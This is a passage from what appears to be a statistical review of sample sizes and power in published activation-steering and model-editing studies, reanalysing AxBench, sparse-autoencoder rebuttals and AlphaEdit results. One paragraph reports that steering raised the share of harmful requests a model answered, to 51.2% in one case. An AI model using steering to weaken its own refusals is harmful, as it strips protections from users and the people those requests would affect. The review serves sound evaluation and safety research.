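Two of the tests that passed used only about 100 prompts. Jung and colleagues measured the share of social events in each story, which varies less than a yes/no score. Their interval at the lowest strength implies a standard error of 2.6 points, so the test could detect a change of about 7 points. Ong and colleagues could detect effects of about 4 points with 96 prompts, because they averaged 20 responses to each prompt across five steering strengths. A requirement of 200 items therefore applies only to yes/no scores with one answer per item.

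*FaithSteer-BENCH* also reports the probability of the target answer, which is more precise than accuracy. For contrastive activation addition, the published variance of the change in probability is usually 0.05 or less. With 50 questions and a variance of 0.04, the standard error is 2.8 points and the minimum detectable effect is 7.9 points. Measured by probability, the benchmark's test against the unchanged model has enough questions, which would raise the count in that class to five out of six. The tally uses accuracy because a change in probability does not always change the model's answer.

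### Error bars and refits

Error bars are most needed in comparisons between methods, because the differences are smaller. Wu and colleagues ran paired significance tests to compare methods for detecting concepts, but their tables of steering scores have no error bars. Jørgensen and Hansen computed bootstrap intervals but show them only in charts. Bas and Novak give average ratings without a measure of spread. Siu and colleagues mark which individual changes are significant.

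With 1,000 prompts per behavior, Bas and Novak's test is probably large enough for a single behavior. They did not publish the standard deviation of the differences between steering and prompting across prompts, so we can't confirm this. If that standard deviation is 50 points, the minimum detectable effect is 4.4 points. In the worst case for a scale from 0 to 100, the minimum detectable effect is 8.9 points.

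Their averages for whole categories are less certain. If a category has ten behaviors and the differences vary across behaviors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the category's average has a standard error of about 6 points. Steering's leads of 2 to 3 points on personality traits and misaligned behaviors are therefore not evidence that it works better on new behaviors of the same kind.

Bas and Novak also treated a response as missing if the grader refused to rate it or gave no clear number. Steering reduced the average coherence rating to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, so it may have produced more missing ratings. The rate of missing ratings for each method would show whether this could have affected the comparison.

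Few of these papers refit their vectors on new training data. *FaithSteer-BENCH* does so three times at each sample size, but only to test how steering works with fewer training examples. Wu and colleagues averaged over three random seeds in a side experiment with ten concepts. One fit per concept is enough when averaging over many concepts, but a claim about one behavior needs several fits.

### When a small test is enough

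Many steering effects are large enough to detect with few items. The biggest gain from contrastive activation addition in *FaithSteer-BENCH* is 34 points, for corrigibility on Gemma 7B. If steering changed 40% of the answers, about 20 questions would be enough to detect a gain of that size. Sprejer and colleagues needed far fewer than their 171 questions to detect an 18-point loss of accuracy, but the same test could not have confirmed that a method was harmless, even if it was.

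An average over several behaviors can also be precise when the individual results are not. *FaithSteer-BENCH* tested contrastive activation addition on eight behaviors in four models. Only eight of the 32 resulting changes in accuracy reach 20 points, but 31 are gains and the other is zero. The table gives each model's t-statistic, which is the average gain divided by its standard error, with the eight behaviors as the sample.

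| Model | Average gain in accuracy (points) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 18.1 | 5.6 |

With eight behaviors, the cutoff for significance is 2.4, so the average gain is well established in every model. (The Llama 2 7B figures include the two identical rows that probably result from a copying error.) But the results provide almost no evidence on whether the method raises accuracy on self-awareness questions in Llama 2 7B, where the reported gain is 2 points. The average also applies only to behaviors like these eight, which earlier steering research had used.

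Li and Kasneci's results are similar. A single condition with 100 requests has a standard error of about 5 points at 25% disagreement, but their headline figures are averages over several conditions and should be more precise. The share of harmful requests answered rose by 10.5, 17.8 and 11.0 points in the three models, which sampling error is unlikely to explain. Li and Kasneci also report the worst condition for each model. Picking the worst of several noisy results makes it look worse than it is, but on Llama 3.1 8B the worst figure rose from 4.7% to 51.2%, far more than such selection could produce.

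A claim that a correction restores the original behavior is harder to support. On the same Llama model, the average was 1.5% without steering and 2.3% with the corrected vector. That difference is small, but showing that the true difference lies within a stated margin would require an equivalence or non-inferiority test. The same applies to false refusals. If steering changed the outcome on only 2% of harmless prompts, about 310 prompts could show that false refusals rose by less than 2 points, and the study used 350 in all. If steering changed the outcome on 5%, the study would need 770.

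### How AxBench tested steering

The best-known dispute in this field concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features. AxBench ranked them far below prompting and fine-tuning in early 2025. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published what they call a partial rebuttal. Both tests score only a few prompts per concept, so sampling error could explain the difference in their results.

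Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists the features of sparse autoencoders with labels written by language models. A typical label is "error messages related to system calls and file operations". They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they drew ten ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice, and generated responses at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

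GPT-4o mini gave each response a 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/f + 1/r}$$

Here $c$, $f$ and $r$ are the concept, fluency and instruction scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. A single zero makes the overall score zero, even if the response is full of the concept but ignores the question.

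The table shows average scores for five of the methods. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1, a steering method that learns to detect and steer a concept at the same time. The average-difference vectors are similar to those of contrastive activation addition.

| Method | Gemma 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 9B, layer 31 |
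|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

### Could sampling error explain the AxBench result?

Sampling error can't explain the large gaps. Scores between 0 and 2 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of at most 2. With 500 concepts, the standard error of the average difference is then at most

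$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.089$$

and the minimum detectable effect is at most 0.25. Prompting beat sparse autoencoders by 0.52 to 0.93, and LoRA beat them by 0.41 to 0.49. Even under this worst-case assumption, every one of those gaps is at least 4.6 standard errors. Five prompts per concept are far too few to judge any single concept, but 500 concepts make the average precise.

Smaller gaps are less certain. The average-difference vector scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the sparse autoencoder in the later layer of each model. Wu and colleagues also report how often each method beat the sparse autoencoder on the same concept, counting a tie as half a win. The average-difference vector won 63.2%, 55.2%, 64.3% and 52.2% of the time in the four settings. The standard error of each rate is at most 2.2 points, so the first three are significantly above 50%, but the last may not be.

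The ranking of the fine-tuning methods is also uncertain. Full fine-tuning took too much compute to run on every concept, so Wu and colleagues tested it on just 20, and only with the smaller model. If differences between methods have a standard deviation of 0.5 across concepts, a test with 20 concepts can detect only gaps of about 0.3 or more. Full fine-tuning and LoRA scored the same in one layer and differed by 0.07 in the other.

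Adding more concepts does not reduce the sampling error in choosing a steering strength. Comparing 14 strengths on only five instructions will often lead to choosing one that is not the best. This lowers the average score of every steering method but does not affect prompting, which has no strength to choose. The benchmark therefore somewhat understates what steering could achieve with more careful tuning.

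The later study suggests that this loss was small. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions per concept, repeatedly choosing the steering strength on 15 and scoring it on the other five. They retested 100 randomly chosen features under their Neuronpedia labels with three times as many tuning instructions as AxBench, and the scores were largely consistent with the AxBench results. With 100 features and scores this low, the average could be off by at most about 0.11 in either direction, so better tuning could still improve the scores modestly, but not by 0.4.

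Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench chose a single strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept in AxBench, so the studies do not differ in this respect.

### How much labels and setup matter

Jørgensen and Hansen changed how they chose and labeled the features. They started from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each sparse autoencoder feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for a tag that matched this pattern. After dropping rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, they kept up to 50 of the best-matching feature-tag pairs per forum.

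On Gemma 9B, the selected features scored roughly 0.6 on several of the 11 forums, about the same as LoRA in AxBench. The sparse autoencoders in AxBench averaged about 0.17 on that model. With 50 features, the increase is about three standard errors even under worst-case assumptions, and it appeared on more than one forum, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the second result too.

Tuning on the test data is also unlikely to be the main cause. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their selection rules by hand using seven of the forums and one layer of the model. They did not use the other four forums or the second layer for this, and they report that results were mostly similar across forums.

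Several comparisons help to separate the remaining explanations:

- **Choice of features.** The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. Some of the improvement therefore comes from picking better features.
- **Simpler labels.** Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones. "Baseball" is probably easier to work into a response than a long technical description, so the new test is partly an easier one.
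- **Steering technique.** Jørgensen and Hansen fixed the feature's activation at a chosen value instead of adding a vector. Wu and colleagues had tried this too and found that it lowered the average score from 0.165 to 0.088, so it probably does not explain the improvement.
- **Sparsity.** The newer study used autoencoders in which fewer features are active at once, but its own check found that this made little difference.

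The two sides largely agree about the labels. Wu and colleagues had written that the poor scores partly reflected Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. They had also used their training examples to choose a better feature for each concept, which improved detection but not steering. Their results probably differ from Jørgensen and Hansen's because they had to find a feature for every concept on their list, including concepts that no feature represents well, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best.

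The studies therefore sample different populations of concepts. AxBench estimates how well a typical listed feature steers a model toward its published label, while the newer study estimates how well the best-matched features steer toward common topics. Both results can be correct, but a researcher who wants to steer toward an arbitrary concept should give more weight to AxBench's.

Jørgensen and Hansen's claim that sparse autoencoders match LoRA is weaker than it looks, because they compared their scores on new concepts with LoRA's scores on the AxBench concepts instead of retraining LoRA on the new ones. Prompting improved when the labels became simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Despite the paper's title, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, prompting still scored higher than their method, which also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

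Grading errors add some uncertainty to both studies. Jørgensen and Hansen show responses that expressed the intended topic but received a concept score of zero, such as one that mentioned horses when the label was "cavalry". In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than the grader, but the trial found no clear bias toward any method.

A direct test would run prompting, LoRA and sparse autoencoders on one list of concepts, drawn at random from a population that both sides accept. If the differences between methods have a standard deviation of 0.5 across concepts, about 200 concepts would be enough to detect an average gap of 0.1. With the 50 concepts from a single forum, the test could detect only gaps of 0.2 or more.

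## How many published editing comparisons are underpowered

Published editing studies usually test enough edits to show whether the new facts took hold, but most of their general-ability tests are too small to rule out a 2-point loss. This tally covers eight papers, mostly from 2025 and 2026, and uses the same targets as the steering tally. As with steering, the papers are not a random sample.

### What an editing test counts

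Many current editors descend from ROME (2022), which changes one fact at a time. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ inside the model as a lookup table, where a key vector for the subject retrieves a value vector for the answer. To make the key $k_1$ retrieve a new value $v_1$, it adds to $W$, in simplified form,

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^{\top}}{k_1^{\top}k_1}$$

so that $(W + \Delta)k_1 = v_1$. MEMIT (2023) spreads such changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts. Neither method guarantees that other facts survive. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a safeguard: before changing the weights, their method removes the part of the change that would alter the lookup for 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia.

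Suppose a researcher edits a model so that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux becomes English instead of French. The test can then count four things:

- edit success: whether the model now prefers "English" to "French" after the sentence used for the edit
- success on rewordings: whether it does so when the question has different words
- neighboring facts: whether it still knows that other French speakers speak French
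- general ability: how well it does on unrelated tasks, such as judging grammar

The first two measure the control effect, and the last two measure the capability effect. On Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues raised edit success from 8% to 99% with 2,000 edits, but the score on neighboring facts fell from 89% to 68% despite the safeguard.

### Prompts about one fact form a cluster

CounterFact, the dataset behind many of these tests, has two rewordings and ten neighbor prompts for each edited fact. A test with 2,000 edits produces 20,000 answers about neighboring facts. The ten answers for one edit tend to be correlated, so the standard error has to be clustered by edit.

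Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the method and calculated standard errors across the 2,000 edits. For neighboring facts on Llama 3 8B, the score was 69.0% with a standard error of 0.64 points. Treating all 20,000 answers as independent would have given a standard error of 0.33 points. The design effect is about 3.8, so the 20,000 answers provide about as much information as 5,200 independent ones.

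The original margins are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues report edit success on this model as 98.90 ± 0.10, but 2,000 yes/no results with that average have a standard error of 0.23. Many of their margins are what we would expect from about 10,000 edits, so they may have pooled several runs.

### Two thousand edits can make a single edited model

In sequential editing, the researcher applies batches of edits one after another to the same copy of the model. Twenty batches of 100 edits produce one edited model, and a different set of 2,000 facts might have damaged it more or less. Edit sets play the same role here as behaviors do in a steering test. The error from variation between them shrinks only with more edited models, and the researcher cannot estimate its size from a single model. If the true change has a standard deviation of 3 points across edit sets, a test of one edited model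 has a minimum detectable effect of at least 8.4 points for a claim about the method, however many questions it uses. With five edit sets, the minimum detectable effect is about 5 points. Ruling out a 2-point loss would take about 16 edit sets.

Some results from Suresh and Hariharan show why replication matters. They measured edit success, fluency (a low score means the generated text is repetitive) and performance on several tasks, including sentiment classification.

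| Model | Edits | Edit success | Fluency | Sentiment score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 99.3% | 569 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 49.0% | 324 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 69.4% | 534 | 0.38 |
| GPT-J | 2,000 | 99.8% | 522 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 48.3% | 312 | 0.77 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 97.8% | 533 | 0.55 |

At 5,000 edits, both models seem to have lost the new facts and the ability to write, yet they still classify sentiment well. At 10,000 edits, the pattern is nearly reversed. The standard errors for edit success are all below 1 point, so the choice of facts to score cannot explain the reversal. The columns may come from separate runs, or a scoring fault may have caused the collapse at 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J really recovered. Repeating each run with new facts would show how much the results vary.

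Later papers have mostly used longer sequences of edits. *MetaKE* (2026) applies 3,000 edits and tests the model after every 500. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) goes up to 20,877 edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) goes up to 30,000. Longer sequences show how damage builds up, but the checkpoints in a run are successive states of one model, not separate edited models.

Two studies use many edited models. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model in their main experiment. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, selected 2,048 examples from each of four datasets and applied the edits in batches of different sizes. With batches of 16, each dataset yields 128 edited models. They also divided the general-ability questions among the edited models, so the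 scores average over many edit sets without requiring more questions.

### The editing table

The remaining three papers in the tally are *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and two recent papers on editing methods. The method in *ManiEdit* (2026) edits longer passages of knowledge, and the one in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) is meant to balance new edits against old knowledge.

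The targets are 200 edits to detect a 10-point change, 785 edits to detect a 5-point difference between methods, and 1,550 questions to rule out a 2-point loss of general ability. Each edit counts as one item, however many prompts it has.

For general ability, the table gives the median number of questions across each paper's tasks, except for Pohl and colleagues, whose conclusions about side effects rest on two large tasks. These figures are upper limits because they assume that each paper used every question. Most of these papers rely on tasks from GLUE, which withholds its test answers, so researchers usually score models on the validation sets. These have 277 questions for RTE (whether one sentence implies another), 408 for MRPC (paraphrases), 872 for SST-2 (sentiment), 1,043 for CoLA (grammar) and 9,815 for MNLI (also implication). MMLU has 14,042.

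| Paper | Design | Items | Reported difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edited against unedited model** | | | | |
| Fang and colleagues | Sequential | 2,000 | +77 to +91 points (CounterFact) | Enough |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Sequential | 2,000 | +2.5 to +91 points (CounterFact) | Enough |
| Yang and colleagues | Fresh copy for each edit | at least 10,000 | 1% to 69% of wrong answers corrected | Enough |
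| Pohl and colleagues | Fresh copy for each 16 edits | 2,048 | +7 to +25 points (CounterFact) | Enough |
| **Leading method against runner-up** | | | | |
| Fang and colleagues | Sequential | 2,000 | 1.0 to 15.6 points (CounterFact) | Enough |
| Yang and colleagues | Fresh copy for each edit | at least 10,000 | 0.1 to 4.2 points (QAEdit) | Enough |
| Pohl and colleagues | Fresh copy for each 16 edits | 2,048 | 0.6 to 11.7 points | Enough |
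| Liu and colleagues | Sequential | 2,000 | 0 to 0.8 points (Llama 3) | Enough |
| **General ability** | | | | |
| Fang and colleagues | 3,000 edits, 6 tasks | at most 960 | No loss | Too few |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 10,000 edits, 9 tasks | at most 1,043 | MMLU down from 0.61 to 0.11 (Llama 3 8B) | Too few |
| *MetaKE* | 3,000 edits, 6 tasks | at most 960 | Nearly flat | Too few |
| *ManiEdit* | 500 edits, 3 tasks | at most 872 | −1.1 to +0.4 points | Too few |
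| *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* | 10,000 edits, 9 tasks | at most 1,319 | Smaller losses than other editors | Too few |
| Pohl and colleagues | 2,048 edits, 2 main tasks | 5,153 and 10,042 | −1.5 and −0.6 points (MEMIT, GPT-J) | Enough |

Nine of the 14 tests were large enough, including all eight tests of edit success but only one of the six general-ability tests. The totals stay the same if editing changes more answers. If it changes only 5% of answers, 770 questions are enough, and all 14 tests would be large enough if the papers used every validation question.

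"Enough" means only that a comparison can reliably detect a 5-point difference. The leading methods in Liu and colleagues' comparison are less than a point apart, and when two methods disagree on 5% of 2,000 edits, a test can reliably detect only differences of 1.4 points or more. The verdicts also don't account for variation between edit sets.

### What the general-ability tests could have missed

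Some tests were smaller than the table assumes. Suresh and Hariharan report F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it predicts a label with the share of that label's cases it finds. A model that always gives the same answer to a two-way question gets an average F1 of 0.33 only if both answers are equally common. This score appears throughout their results for MRPC and CoLA, but a model that always gives the same answer would not get it on either full validation set, because about 70% of the examples in each have the same label.

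The tests must therefore have used balanced subsets. MRPC's validation set has 129 non-paraphrases, so a balanced subset has at most 258 questions. Suresh and Hariharan used the official AlphaEdit code, so Fang and colleagues probably tested similar subsets.

The next table shows the smallest drop in accuracy that tests of different sizes detect with 80% power.

| Questions | 10% disagreement (points) | 25% disagreement (points) |
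|---|---|---|
| 258 (balanced MRPC) | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 872 (SST-2) | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 1,043 (CoLA) | 2.7 | 4.3 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit preserves the model's original performance after 3,000 edits. In the rerun on Llama 3 8B, the six scores changed by −4, −3, −9, +5, −1 and 0 points, an average loss of 2. With the six tasks as the sample, the lower end of the one-sided 95% interval is a loss of nearly 6 points. The results are therefore consistent with both no loss and a substantial one.

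The 5-point gain came from RTE, where the unedited model scored 0.28, lower than if it had always given the same answer. As the model deteriorated, its RTE score rose further, to 0.51 after 7,000 edits. Including such a task in an average hides damage on other tasks.

*ManiEdit* reports accuracy within 1% to 2% of the unedited model after 500 edits. If it used the full validation sets and 10% of answers changed, the 1.1-point drop on CoLA would be compatible with a true loss of 2.7 points, and the unchanged MRPC score with a true loss of 2.6. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* adds harder tests, including the coding benchmark HumanEval, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a drop of nearly 7 points could go undetected.

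These tests are still large enough to detect a collapse in performance. In the rerun, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.85 to 0.33 on sentiment and from 0.54 to 0.16 on MMLU after 1,000 edits. *ManiEdit* reports that models edited with two rival methods fell to near-zero accuracy on all three tasks after 100 edits. Guessing would give about 50% on these two-way tasks, so those models had probably stopped giving valid answers.

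### When more edits only make a wrong answer more precise

Yang and colleagues investigated why edits that succeed in research papers often fail in ordinary use. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and tried to correct the answers each model had originally got wrong. Under the usual test, six editing methods succeeded about 96% of the time. When Llama 2 7B had to answer the questions normally, the average success rate was 38.5%.

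The usual test makes it easier for the model to score well. It repeats the exact prompt used for the edit and supplies the correct earlier words while the model predicts the next one. It also cuts off the answer at the length of the correct one and gives credit for partial matches. In a normal test, the prompt includes added instructions, the model writes until it stops, and another language model judges whether the answer is right.

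Controlled experiments with 3,000 questions on Llama 3 8B changed one of these features at a time. Without instructions, removing the cutoff so that the model could finish its answer lowered ROME's success from 95.4% to 47.8%, because the model often gave the right answer and then repeated itself or added something false. With instructions, success fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

With more than 10,000 edits, a 96% success rate has a margin of error of less than half a point. A larger sample would narrow that margin, but the score would still be a poor measure of performance in normal use. The editors also ranked differently in normal use. On Llama 2, GRACE scored higher than ROME in the usual test (98.3% against 95.5%), but in normal use it corrected only 1.2% of answers, against ROME's 58.5%.

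Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits in sequence. The average success rate fell to about 10%, although it was still 40.5% for fine-tuning. Each result comes from one edited model, but most methods collapsed on all three base models, and the drops were far larger than the choice of questions could explain.

### Rankings that change with the metric and batch size

Pohl and colleagues found that the best editor can depend on how a study scores the answers. They compared MEMIT, fine-tuning with LoRA, and two methods that put the new facts in the prompt. The in-context method includes every fact in the batch, while the retriever includes only the four closest to the question. The table shows CounterFact scores for GPT-J with batches of 16 edits.

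| Scoring method | MEMIT | In-context | Retriever | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer is likelier than the old one | 86.6% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 68.8% |
| Each word of the new answer is the model's top choice | 31.2% | 39.1% | 36.5% | 35.6% |
| New answer appears in generated text | 46.2% | 51.1% | 50.5% | 44.2% |

MEMIT comes first by one measure, last by another and third by the remaining one. With 2,048 edits and 40% disagreement, the minimum detectable effect is about 4 points, so MEMIT's 6.6-point lead in the first row and its 7.9-point deficit in the second are both too large to be noise. On GPT-2 XL, its lead by the first measure is 1.3 points, which could be noise.

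Searching generated text for the answer also causes errors. In one case, a model was asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi had worked, and the scoring program marked its answer correct because it mentioned Rome, though as his birthplace. People who checked 200 answers found more of these false matches in longer text.

The number of edits made at once also changes the ranking. On MQuAKE, whose questions combine several facts, the in-context method beat MEMIT 37.7% to 14.8% with one edit at a time. With 512 edits, MEMIT led 10.9% to 8.3% because the facts no longer fitted in the prompt. A study that uses only one batch size cannot detect this reversal, however many facts it tests.

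### Missing negative examples

An ordinary editing test includes only questions for which the new answer is correct. A model that outputs "English" whenever Danielle Darrieux's name appears would pass. Liu and colleagues added questions for which the new answer is wrong, such as asking the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tested nine editing methods on four datasets, with 2,000 edits each. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after AlphaEdit edits.

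| Dataset | Ordinary question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

The first three rows suggest that editing often ties a name to an answer regardless of what the sentence means. On Wiki-CounterFact, however, models edited with any of the nine methods gave the new answer to at most 8.2% of negated questions for Llama 3 and 14.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result for this dataset when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Unedited language models can also handle negation badly. Asking the same negated questions about facts the model learned in training would show how much of the problem comes from the edits.

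In a second test, the model had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. On Qwen 2.5 7B, AlphaEdit's score on Multi-CounterFact fell from 86.0% to 31.2%. The right answer was always "true", so a model that tended to answer "false" would score badly even if it had learned the facts. A tendency to answer "true" may explain why another editor, EMMET, rose from 38.2% to 74.1% on MQuAKE. Including an equal number of false statements would distinguish knowledge from a preference for either answer.

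The same experiments also cast doubt on a large gap between methods. Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit beat MEMIT by 33 points in edit success on Llama 3. Liu and colleagues gave every method AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits, and MEMIT then scored 98.2% against AlphaEdit's 95.6%. Both studies used 2,000 edits, but Liu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model and stricter scoring, so the comparison is not exact. Still, much of AlphaEdit's original lead probably came from that protection rather than from its safeguard for the Wikipedia facts.
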